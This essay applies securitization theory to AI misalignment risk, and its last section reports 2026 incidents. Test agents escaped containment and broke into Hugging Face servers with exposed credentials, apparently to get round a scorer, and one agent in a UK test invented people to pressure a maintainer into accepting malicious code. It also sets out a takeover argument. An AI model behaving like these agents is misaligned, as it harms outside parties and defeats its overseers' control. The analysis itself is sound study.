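# Securitization theory applied to AI misalignment risk

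## The theory of securitization and the problem of misalignment

Securitization, in the study of international relations, is the process by which a political community comes to accept an issue as an existential threat, a danger to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. A group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, now known as the Copenhagen School, developed the idea around the end of the Cold War. They wanted to explain why some dangers bring out armies and emergency laws while others, just as deadly, bring out committees. (Bankers use the same word for turning loans into tradable securities, which has nothing to do with the matter.)

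In AI research, misalignment is a mismatch between an AI system's goals or behaviour and what its developers or users intended. Some people who build these systems believe that a badly misaligned one could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, without anyone intending it. This sounds like a claim about security. Judging whether governments and publics have treated it as one, and whether they should, requires understanding both misalignment and securitization theory in some detail.

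### Security as something people do with words

During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to widen the study of security beyond the military defence of the state to include the environment, welfare and migration. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought that they first needed to define what makes a problem a security problem. If everything that harms people counts, "security" becomes another name for whatever is politically desirable and explains nothing. He looked at how states had handled security in practice and identified three features: urgency, a claim by the state to extraordinary means, and a threat so basic that a community that fails to meet it will be unable to decide anything else.

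Wæver took the mechanism of securitization from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962. Austin had noticed that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, or who names a ship, changes a state of affairs by speaking, and it makes no sense to ask whether the words are true. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. Wæver proposed that "security" works in the same way. A minister who declares that some development endangers national security thereby moves it into a special area of government and claims a right to use whatever means will stop it.

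Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, smoke from a coal-fired power plant kills about two hundred people a year in a city downwind. Regulators hold hearings, the owner's lawyers dispute the figures, and parliament passes a bill that gives the plant eight years to fit filters. In the second, a missile from a neighbouring state kills about two hundred people in the same city in one night, and the government calls up reservists, censors the press and gets new powers from parliament in an afternoon. The number of deaths does not explain why the responses differ. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) makes a similar comparison with real cases, noting that road traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet only terrorism has been used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

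### The elements of a securitization

Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed Wæver's essay into a full framework in *Security* (1998), and most later work starts from the parts they named.

The speaker, or securitizing actor, is whoever declares that something faces an existential threat. Anyone can try to securitize an issue, but ministers, generals and heads of large firms have an advantage because audiences already give weight to what they say.

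The referent object is the thing that the speaker presents as threatened and that has a claim to survive. In 1995 Wæver tied the concept closely to the state. He doubted that "global security" meant much, since it had no tradition of practice. The only other referent object he accepted was society, which survives by keeping its identity as a state survives by keeping its sovereignty. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) described five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental) and allowed the referent object to be a currency, a religious community or a single species. Securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity, was later named macrosecuritization.

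What counts as an existential threat depends on the referent object. If that object is the state, the loss of sovereignty is an existential threat even if no citizen dies, while a power plant that kills two hundred people a year for a century is not. This explains much of the difference between the two responses, because the missile threatens the state's rule over the city and the smoke does not, however many people it kills.

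Extraordinary measures are actions that suspend or override normal rules, rights or procedures in the name of survival: censorship, detention without trial, seizure of property, war. Large spending does not qualify if a parliament approves it after debate and under its usual rules.

The audience is the people whose acceptance makes such measures legitimate, whether the public, the legislature, or a circle of officials and officers. It hardly appears in the 1995 essay, where Wæver wrote that a security problem exists when elites declare that it does. The 1998 book made acceptance central, which is why its distinction between a securitizing move and a securitization matters.

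### From a move to a securitization

Suppose the health minister, tired of hearings, says on television that the smoke will destroy the city unless the government seizes the plant tonight. She has made a securitizing move. If her colleagues change the subject and the hearings continue, it remains only a move, and under the rule in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, the securitization has failed. If parliament agrees that the city's survival is at stake and lets her take the plant without a court order, the securitization is complete, and the smoke has become a security issue, as the missile was.

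Securitization theory places any issue on a range from non-political to political to securitized. Non-political issues are those that neither the state nor public debate touches, as the smoke was while residents took it for bad weather. An issue becomes political when it calls for government decisions and public money, and when people argue about it openly. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2011) notes that politicizing an issue means both claiming that it matters and opening it to dispute. Securitizing it means making the strongest possible claim of importance and closing the dispute.

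*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) summarizes three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed: the form of the speech, the position of the speaker, and the historical resonance of the threat. A prime minister who speaks of missiles in a city with bomb shelters from the last war meets all three. The health minister has a recognized post, but the threat has little historical resonance because few people have ever thought of smoke as an attack. Wæver adds that the speaker must have the means to block the development in question, and he stresses that a failed move has negative consequences. He gives the example of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, the regimes there had answered unrest by declaring the socialist order in danger, which worked because the ruling circle rallied behind whoever said so. In the last crisis, no one at the top wanted to make that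 declaration, and the regimes fell from the centre outward.

Securitization theory is weak on how an observer would know that an audience has accepted a move. The 1998 book requires only that the argument gain enough resonance for emergency measures to become possible to legitimize, even if the measures do not follow. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds this criterion vague, with good reason. A change of policy might serve as evidence of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences with different powers. The review cites Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win the public's moral support, but he won Parliament's formal consent, which was enough to go to war. It therefore makes sense to look first for the audience that can authorize the measures.

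### Constructed threats and real ones

Missiles and smoke are real dangers, but speakers and audiences construct their status as security matters, which brings special powers. Doctors can establish how many people the smoke kills whether or not a minister gives a speech about it. Wæver writes that environmental threats are generally unintentional but no less serious for that, and he asks whether treating them as security problems is wise.

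Whether officials have securitized a danger is therefore a separate question from how grave the danger is. A securitized danger may still be real, and even a grave one does not by itself justify suspending the law. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, draws the political lesson that if defining a threat is a choice, citizens can hold leaders to account for the definition, whereas on the older view they could blame leaders only for failing to act against the threat.

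### Why the Copenhagen School prefers ordinary politics

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, as Hansen quotes them, call it the preferable "long-range option". This preference goes back to the Cold War, when governments in the Eastern bloc could block almost any change by calling it a threat to the system. The Western politicians who pursued détente tried to give them fewer occasions to do so. Wæver drew the slogan "less security, more politics!" from this history.

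Wæver's reasons also apply outside Eastern Europe. People in power decide when to invoke security, and they can do so to keep control of an issue they are losing. Treating a problem as a security issue also implies a standard response, in which the state defends its people against an outside enemy, and that response may fit the problem poorly. Soldiers around the power plant would do little to protect people from its pollution. Wæver quotes Buzan's suggestion that it may be better to make producers and consumers account for environmental costs in their ordinary transactions than to give the state wartime emergency powers.

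The preference for open debate over emergency measures usually holds, but it has exceptions. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics think the climate crisis is so dire that only securitization could mobilize enough effort against it. Ending an emergency also does not always lead to open debate. Hansen distinguishes several ways an issue can stop being treated as an emergency. People may resolve the danger and then argue freely about what remains, or a new threat may replace the old one. In a third case, which she calls silencing, the issue drops out of politics and the people at risk are no longer heard. Riskification is a middle course, in which a government treats a danger as a lasting risk and takes precautions to reduce it without declaring an emergency.

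### Revisions of the theory

Much of the later argument concerns a tension in the 1998 book. The article *WMD, WMD, WMD* observes that the book treats securitization as an act performed by saying the words, like a wedding vow, but then describes a speaker offering an argument that an audience comes to accept. That process is persuasion, which works only through its effect on listeners.

Balzacq calls the view of securitization as a speech act, like a vow, "philosophical". He favours a "sociological" view, in which securitization is a strategic process of persuasion whose outcome depends on the setting, the audience's existing feelings and beliefs, and the power of each side. The same speech about missiles could therefore persuade an audience that remembers bombardment but fail with one that does not. Speakers use metaphors, emotions, silence and even lies. Because the audience takes shape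 during the exchange, the researcher must identify it in each case. Vuori keeps the speech-act view and argues that it can take context seriously while keeping responsibility with the speakers.

McDonald accepts that securitization theory is useful but objects that it is narrow. It focuses on the words of dominant figures, and so misses people without a platform and images such as the television pictures of 11 September 2001. It also focuses on the moment of the speech, though a sense of threat may build up over years. Because it defines security only in terms of danger, it cannot account for a community that understands security as something to provide, for example to refugees. McDonald worries, partly on moral grounds, that scholars who study only how the powerful talk about threats may help them keep their power.

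A more radical change came from the Paris School, a group of researchers around Didier Bigo who study routine practice instead of speech. They argue that border guards, police analysts and other "managers of unease" turn things into security problems by sorting, watching and recording them every day. This requires no dramatic announcement or visible break with the rules. The country that the missile hit probably had radar crews, watch lists and evacuation drills long before that night. These had already made missiles a security matter, while no comparable group of professionals monitored the smoke.

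### What misalignment is

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, which only partly captures what the developers want. A system can learn to score well in unintended ways, or apply what it learned in situations where it produces behaviour they did not want. Misalignment is the resulting mismatch between the developers' aims and the system's behaviour, whether trivial or grave.

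Unlike misalignment, misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a model write convincing fake letters from a bank. The system may be doing just what its user asked. Ordinary malfunction is a failure at a task, such as a program crashing or misreading a blurred scan, whereas a misaligned system may be highly competent at pursuing something nobody asked for. The border between the two is not sharp, since a training flaw can produce plain errors as well as unwanted aims. The distinction still matters in practice because greater skill tends to reduce malfunction but may make misalignment worse.

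A mild case of misalignment became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had wanted a more helpful assistant, but it said afterwards that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

Writers often conflate misalignment with loss of control, a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, stop or contain what it does. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though most misaligned behaviour ends when somebody notices it and switches the system off. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, if a person releases a system that nobody can then recall.

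In the earlier example of hundreds of deaths from a missile or from smoke, AI misuse resembles the missile because somebody chose the target. Misalignment is more like the smoke because no person intends the harm. The comparison is imperfect because a capable AI system, unlike smoke, might look for a way around the safeguards against it.

### What must be shown

From the theory and these definitions comes a list of things to establish before anyone can say that misalignment is securitized.

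1. A speaker whose word carries weight has presented misalignment itself as the danger. Alarm about terrorists with AI tools, or about a rival state's lead in the technology, concerns something else.
2. The speaker has named a referent object and claimed that its survival is at stake, with so little time left that ordinary procedure would come too late.
3. The speaker has asked for measures that suspend or override normal rules. A request for research money, or for a safety standard that goes through the legislature in the usual way, stays within politics.
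4. An audience with the power to authorize those measures has accepted the claim. Open letters and worried opinion polls may show resonance, but they do not show authorization.
5. Misalignment carried the argument. Where a government has several reasons for an emergency step, the record must show that it would not have had its platform without this one.
6. If there was no such speech, security agencies have nonetheless made misalignment part of their daily work of watching, sorting and restricting. That would be securitization in Bigo's sense, and it could be present where every item above is missing.

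## Whether a threat without an enemy can be securitized

An enemy appears nowhere on that list. There is a short argument that one belongs at the top of it, and that misalignment therefore fails before anybody has made a speech:

1. Securitization needs an existential threat.
2. An existential threat needs an enemy.
3. Misalignment has no human enemy.
4. So nobody can securitize misalignment.

The first premise is part of the definition of securitization. The third is true of misalignment as distinct from misuse, but the argument then works only if "enemy" always means a human enemy, and some people would call the AI system itself the enemy. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which applies well beyond AI. If it is true, nobody can securitize climate change, an epidemic or an asteroid either. Governments have had many chances to try, so past cases can be used to test the premise.

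### Why an enemy might be necessary

The premise owes most to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. In *The Concept of the Political* (1927), Schmitt argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, as morality rests on that between good and evil. A quarrel over religion or wages becomes political once it is bitter enough to divide people into groups that might kill each other. He concluded that humanity as a whole cannot wage war because it has no enemy, at least on this planet.

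Michael Williams, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2003 that securitization theory has roots in Schmitt. Schmitt held that no subject is political by nature, and the Copenhagen School holds the same about security. In both accounts, a subject gains that status through intensity, when people come to believe that survival is at stake and that the rules may have to be set aside. A theory this close to Schmitt's might be expected to keep his idea of the enemy too. Williams did not think that the Copenhagen School had ended up with Schmitt's politics, because a securitizing claim has to persuade an audience, which can argue back.

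Wæver himself gives the premise some support. He describes security as a field that developed around one will trying to override another. Its model is war, in which each side tries to compel the other until one submits. A blockade can fit this model without a shot being fired, because someone is still making demands, whereas a drought involves no demands. Wæver writes that the lack of intention takes environmental threats "out of the realm of will", and on this logic he doubts that "environmental security" makes sense. However, he offers the point to explain why the concept is so disputed, not as an argument against it.

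In 1990 the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against treating the environment as a matter of national security. Jessica Tuchman Mathews had proposed widening national security to include resources and the environment, and *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, presents the two as the opposing sides of the debate. Deudney listed four differences between organized violence and environmental damage. Environmental damage kills people, but so do disease, ageing and accidents, and nobody calls those security threats. It ignores borders, and the people who cause it often live in the same country as the people it harms. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, while protecting the environment means changing how everyone builds, farms and gets rid of waste. The last difference is intention. States mobilize, buy weapons and fight with fairly definite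 aims, whereas pollution is almost always an unintended side effect of other activities, and Deudney wrote that the enemy here is "we" and not "they".

Deudney argued well that linking security to the environment was muddled and dangerous, but he did not show that it was impossible. Part of his worry was that the link might catch on. If Americans came to see pollution as a threat to the nation, he thought, they might care more about deforestation in Brazil than about their own centuries of clearing forests. In an extreme case, one state might use its neighbour's pollution as a reason to intervene. He expected the security label to create an enemy where there had been none, rather than to require one from the start.

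### What the definition requires

The Copenhagen School's definition of an existential threat does not require an enemy. Jaap de Wilde, in *Environmental Security Deconstructed*, defines such a threat as an event that would put the referent object in an emergency or destroy it, and an event can happen without anyone causing it. The 1998 book's chapter on the environment includes dangers that no human causes, such as a large meteorite strike.

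De Wilde sorts the environmental agenda under six headings, including ecosystems, energy and food, and only one concerns violent conflict. He describes the whole agenda as humankind's struggle with the dynamics of its own culture. When he lists institutions with extraordinary rights in emergencies, he puts fire brigades and ambulances first and armies last. Firefighters may break down a stranger's door whether an arsonist or a faulty plug started the fire.

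A defender of the second premise could answer that the 1998 book overlooks what its theory took from Schmitt. But Schmitt's idea of an enemy is too narrow to support the premise. *‘Postmodernising’ Security* (Library of Social Science, 2015) explains that his enemy is another political community that one recognizes as an equal. War with it is always possible but stays within limits, and the enemy is not a foe to convert or annihilate. A virus is not an enemy in this sense, and neither is a terrorist network whose members a government refuses to treat as lawful combatants. Yet the war on terror after 2001 is one of the first examples people give of securitization, so a premise that rules it out is too strong.

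Some policy writers were already using the phrase "threats without enemies" in 1993 for dangers that nobody creates on purpose and that armies are poorly suited to meet. In *Actorless Threats*, Bazilian, Goldthau and Westphal (2021) use the title term for climate change and pandemics. They argue that human activity helps to produce both, but that the harm is hard to trace to its causes and may occur far from them in time and place. They point out that COVID-19 had killed more people than all but the largest wars.

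They also concede a good deal to the other side. In their account, the American security apparatus struggles with dangers that have no clear instigator, enemy or location, and a UN body used to dealing with states, warlords and insurgencies hardly recognizes such a category. This suggests that the second premise describes what security officials are trained for, which may change. They mostly propose staff, budgets, common reporting standards and more resilient institutions, nearly all of which a parliament could approve through ordinary procedures. They want governments to think of pandemics and climate change as security matters, but this is not yet securitization by the Copenhagen School's standard because they are not asking anyone to suspend the rules.

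### Three precedents

Definitions determine only whether a threat without an enemy could be securitized in principle. Finding out whether audiences accept emergency measures against a danger that nobody intends requires looking at what happened when speakers tried to persuade them.

| Case | Who spoke | Who accepted | Rules broken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change at the UN Security Council | Britain in 2007; Ireland and Niger in 2021 | 12 of 15 members in 2021, but not Russia, which had a veto | None | Mentions of climate in resolutions on particular conflicts |
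| COVID-19 | Heads of government and health officials | Parliaments and, for the most part, the public | Freedom of movement and assembly; election dates; limits on rule by decree | Most powers lapsed within about three years |
| Asteroids | Astronomers and space agencies | Legislatures that fund the searches; the UN General Assembly | None | Permanent monitoring and a deflection test |

Britain used its presidency of the Security Council in April 2007 to hold the Council's first debate on climate change. The Council had discussed HIV/AIDS, another threat without an enemy, in 2000. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, said that climate change was a matter of collective security, not narrow national security. The ambassador of Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific island states, compared the danger to those states with the danger that guns and bombs pose to large nations.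 Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries, replied that the Council was the wrong place to discuss climate change, and China agreed. The debate ended without a resolution or a formal statement.

In February 2021, Bazilian and colleagues wrote that Germany had firmly established climate risk on the UN Security Council's agenda. That December, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate risk a regular part of the UN's conflict prevention work. More than a hundred states co-sponsored it and twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

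Russia's ambassador said that the draft would distract the Council from the genuine sources of conflict, which comes close to the second premise, and that it would give the Council a pretext to intervene in almost any country. He feared extraordinary measures, but the sponsors had not asked for any, and the resolution would have produced reports and advisers. De Wilde notes that campaigners outside government often use the language of security just to get an issue onto the political agenda. Small island states with no seat on the Council were in much the same position. The House of Commons did something similar in May 2019, when it declared an "environment and climate emergency" without a vote or any new emergency powers for ministers.

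The response to COVID-19 was very different. On 16 March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French several times in one broadcast that they were at war. He said they were fighting not an army or another nation but an invisible, elusive enemy. He confined people to their homes from noon the next day and postponed the second round of the local elections. Within a week the French parliament had created a "state of health emergency", under which the prime minister could restrict movement, close businesses and requisition goods by decree. Hungary's parliament went further on 30 March and let the government rule by decree with no end date. Ten European states gave formal notice that they were departing from parts of the European Convention on Human Rights. Speakers with authority had claimed that a virus left no time for ordinary procedure, and the bodies that could authorize emergency measures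 had done so.

A strict reader might object that the virus was never an existential threat, because it killed millions of people but did not endanger any state's sovereignty. That may be right, but it doesn't support the second premise, since the same would have been true if a hostile government had released the virus on purpose. A stronger objection is that Macron still called the virus an enemy. Perhaps audiences need to hear the word, even when it can only be a figure of speech. But a microbe has no intentions and cannot surrender. If calling it an enemy is enough to satisfy the second premise, the premise no longer excludes anything, including a misaligned AI system, which a minister could call an enemy just as easily.

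With asteroids there is nobody even to blame for carelessness, and a large enough one could end civilization. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find most of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. The UN General Assembly welcomed plans for an international warning network in 2013. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. In February 2025 astronomers estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to wreck a city, would hit the Earth in 2032. The warning network had already issued a notice about it. After more measurements, the estimate fell almost to zero within a week of that peak.

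No government declared an emergency, and it is hard to see how declaring one would have helped. It might help if a larger asteroid were more likely to hit. The 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in outer space, so a state that wanted to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear warhead would have to break the treaty or find a way around it. So far, that problem has been left to lawyers and engineers.

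None of these dangers had an enemy behind it, so the lack of one cannot explain why governments broke rules over COVID-19 but kept to them over climate change and asteroids. Speed explains more of the difference, since the pandemic spread around the world in weeks and months, while, as Bazilian and colleagues point out, changes in sea ice and drought will take decades to become as stark. Governments also need to be able to do something about the danger. In de Wilde's view, a risk beyond anyone's grasp can hardly be securitized, and alarming reports about climate change lose their political pull once they imply that action will come too late. Quarantine is an old remedy that each government could order alone, whereas cutting the world's emissions requires agreement among governments that disagree about who should pay. Three cases are not many, though, and they differ in other ways too. For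 example, a president with a majority in parliament has an easier audience than a diplomat who faces five vetoes.

### Blame and routine

On a weaker version of the second premise, a threat can be securitized without an enemy but will not stay securitized for long unless someone finds one.

COVID-19 fits this fairly well. By mid-March 2020, President Donald Trump was calling the disease "the Chinese virus". A few days later, American health officials issued an order that let border agents expel migrants without the usual hearing. It stayed in force until May 2023, long after most Americans had gone back to offices and restaurants. In Europe, the European Union tried to override the Brexit settlement's Northern Ireland Protocol to control vaccine exports, which Bazilian and colleagues take as a sign that governments had begun to treat a common danger as a contest with one another. Hungary's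 government let its pandemic emergency lapse in the spring of 2022 and declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. A military threat thus replaced a disease, which is the kind of replacement Hansen describes.

People have also linked environmental dangers to human adversaries. When Greenpeace defended the whales, de Wilde notes, it directed its campaign at the Japanese and Norwegian fishing industries. During the 1990s many analysts expected states to fight over water and farmland. In a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Simon Dalby concludes that detailed fieldwork had dispelled much of the alarm about these "ecowars" by 2000. But the habit of looking for human adversaries persisted. In 2003 a scenario of abrupt climate change commissioned by the Pentagon had the United States strengthening its borders against starving migrants from the Caribbean and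 Latin America.

The other common outcome is that the government creates an office to handle the threat. The Clinton administration issued several statements that described environmental problems as security concerns. According to the Wilson Center, it also created a directorate at the National Security Council, an office in the Department of Defense and a post of under secretary of state to deal with them. Ordinary procedure governed all of these. De Wilde thinks this is what usually happens when governments build institutions around a danger. Even an army spends most of its time in ordinary politics, arguing about money, personnel and working hours until an emergency comes. He adds that a long stalemate has the same effect, because a dispute over extraordinary measures becomes ordinary politics if it lasts long enough. The Security Council, for example, had been arguing about climate change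 for fourteen years when Russia cast its veto.

Routine policy can handle a threat well. American action against ozone depletion in the late 1980s was unusually effective. *A Greening of National Security?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports the view of a scholar named Levy that this may have been partly because people saw the problem as a straightforward public health and chemical hazard. Levy feared that a security alarm would have drawn attention to the costs of acting as well as to the danger. Planetary defence has also become competent, routine work without first going through an emergency.

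Wæver's idea of a contest of wills helps explain both outcomes. A war ends by surrender or treaty, but an emergency over a virus can't, so officials have to decide for themselves when it is over. They can let their emergency powers lapse or use them against someone who can give in.

The French parliament granted emergency powers against a danger that no one had intended, so the second premise is false. A threat can be securitized without an enemy, and the argument that nobody can securitize misalignment therefore fails. The premise is more accurate as a prediction that an enemy will be identified afterwards, at least where there is someone to suspect. Asteroids have gone for decades without being linked to an enemy because there is no one to suspect. With misalignment, a government could suspect the firms that train AI systems or their foreign competitors, and if it came to treat misalignment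 as an emergency, it would probably start looking for culprits early.

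## A misaligned AI as enemy, accident or rival's weapon

A government looking for someone to blame for misalignment can blame the AI system itself, in a way it could not blame a storm or a virus. A storm does not change course to avoid a sea wall, and a virus can evolve past a vaccine only through blind variation. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own, can study an obstacle, plan a way around it and try something else if the plan fails. If the agent is misaligned, the obstacle may be a safeguard its developers built to control it.

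Officials who want to raise the alarm about a misaligned AI can describe it in at least three ways: as an enemy, an accident or a rival's weapon. Their choice strongly influences who takes charge.

Calling the AI an enemy agent means claiming that its aims conflict with ours and that it will work against attempts to stop it. The evidence is signs that a system plans, hides what it is doing or resists being switched off. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would take charge because they train for opponents who react. They would try to defeat the system by cutting it off and disabling every copy.

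The same system can also be seen as a defective product, and the danger as an accident the developer is accountable for. Most of the evidence is then in the developer's records of how it trained the system, what its tests rewarded and which alarms its staff ignored. The developer would do most of the work, much as an aircraft manufacturer does after a crash, supervised by regulators, courts and independent investigators. The remedy is to fix the problem by retraining the system, containing it better or withdrawing it.

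Other officials may care about a misaligned AI mainly because of a rival state. The rival might release one on purpose, lose control of one through haste, or exploit one that had escaped from somebody else. Deliberate release is misuse, even if the system then does things that nobody planned. On this view, the evidence would be intelligence about the rival's laboratories and intentions, defence ministries and diplomats would be in charge, and the remedy would be deterrence. Deterrence may make the rival government more careful, but it has no effect on the AI and cannot prevent an accident that nobody saw coming.

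### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it had intended to keep the agents off the internet. Agents began getting past that restriction on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

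Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks had no legitimate solution because of an unnoticed flaw in the test.

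Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but they had found a way to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked another company partly to get round this check. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

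This finding about motive is uncertain because it rests on what the agents wrote while working and on an AI model's sorting of the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the AI tools they used were often unreliable. The two accounts of the motive overlap a good deal, and neither involves a grudge against Hugging Face.

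### The intrusion under each description

Anyone who wanted to present these agents as an enemy would have plenty of material. They divided the work, took assignments from coordinators and looked for ways past automatic security checks. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

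The label still fits badly. The agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to software. A few held back on ethical grounds. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". When Hugging Face shut the agents out, one of them took the error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, whereas an enemy would probably have recognized a counterattack. Defeating the agents also took no military skill. Hugging Face did it largely by revoking their access, and most of the leading agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

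Product failure explains more of what happened. By OpenAI's account, agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the internal software service they were using as a message board. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI responded with repairs: stronger containment, monitoring of the agents' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents.

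The weakness of this description is that the company that made the product also holds the evidence. OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could investigate, agreed the questions with them and could redact anything that was not public. The questions did not include whether its safeguards had been adequate. The Decoder reported that in late July, shortly before the investigation began, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

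No foreign state took part in the intrusion, but it could easily have looked like the work of one. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A government that blamed a rival during those days and retaliated would have punished a state that had done nothing. The description of a misaligned AI as a rival's weapon works better as a forecast. OpenAI concludes that hostile groups may adopt collectives of autonomous agents for their own attacks, which would be misuse. The July agents show that such a collective can work, but not that any state has built one.

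A second incident came to light in Britain in August. *Incident Report* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

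The case for calling this agent an enemy is stronger because it set out to deceive people, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely considered. But AISI cannot say when the agent understood that the people were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI also accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had the developers' cyber filters switched off, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though a legitimate solution was available.

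The difference between models also points towards a product failure. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The numbers are small and the set-up was unusual, but a gap that wide suggests that the behaviour depends partly on how a developer builds and trains a model, and so that a developer could reduce it. However, AISI, which built neither model, ran the test and switched off the filters, so a description that makes only the developer answerable leaves out AISI's role.

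### Whether intent matters

The word "intent" can mean ill will or purpose, and an AI could have a purpose without ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known account of how this might lead to human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose. A system much more capable than people would pursue those preferences without caring about people either way. It would take the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or build a competitor.

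Such a system would try to disarm people to serve its goals, without feeling any hatred. That puts it in what Wæver called the realm of will, unlike pollution. It would not be an enemy in Schmitt's sense, because it would not belong to a political community that people recognized as an equal. "Adversary" may be the better word, in the engineering sense of anything that adapts to one's defences, whatever its feelings.

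The July agents were adversaries in this limited sense, but headlines about agents that "go rogue" also imply that they abandoned their assignment, which these agents never did. On one argument, agents do not go rogue at all, because they keep doing what their training and instructions reward, and the fault lies with whoever specified it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is fair if the goal was an honest measurement, but not if it was a passing score, since the agents were pursuing one.

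The argument against "rogue" is right about where the agents' aims came from, but it goes too far if it implies they are as blameless as a faulty valve. One agent reasoned that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face, whereas a valve does not register the limit it exceeds. For anyone designing a containment system, an agent that recognizes a rule and works around it is a different problem from one that never understood the rule, whether or not either has intentions in the full human sense.

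In an emergency, though, nobody has time to settle what an AI intends, and a definition of lost control can leave intent out. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review op-ed on military AI, proposes that control has failed when accountable people cannot, in the time available, prevent, interrupt or contain a consequential action outside the system's authority. It distinguishes this from a mere breach of limits and from cases where the records are too poor to tell. It classes the British incident as a breach followed by containment.

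By the same standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, because it did not notice them until six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face. The cause was mostly inattention. The staff on call in June could have stopped the earlier run but saw no need to, which again supports treating the episode as a product failure. A system that defeated its operators' efforts to stop it would meet the same definition and would be much more worrying.

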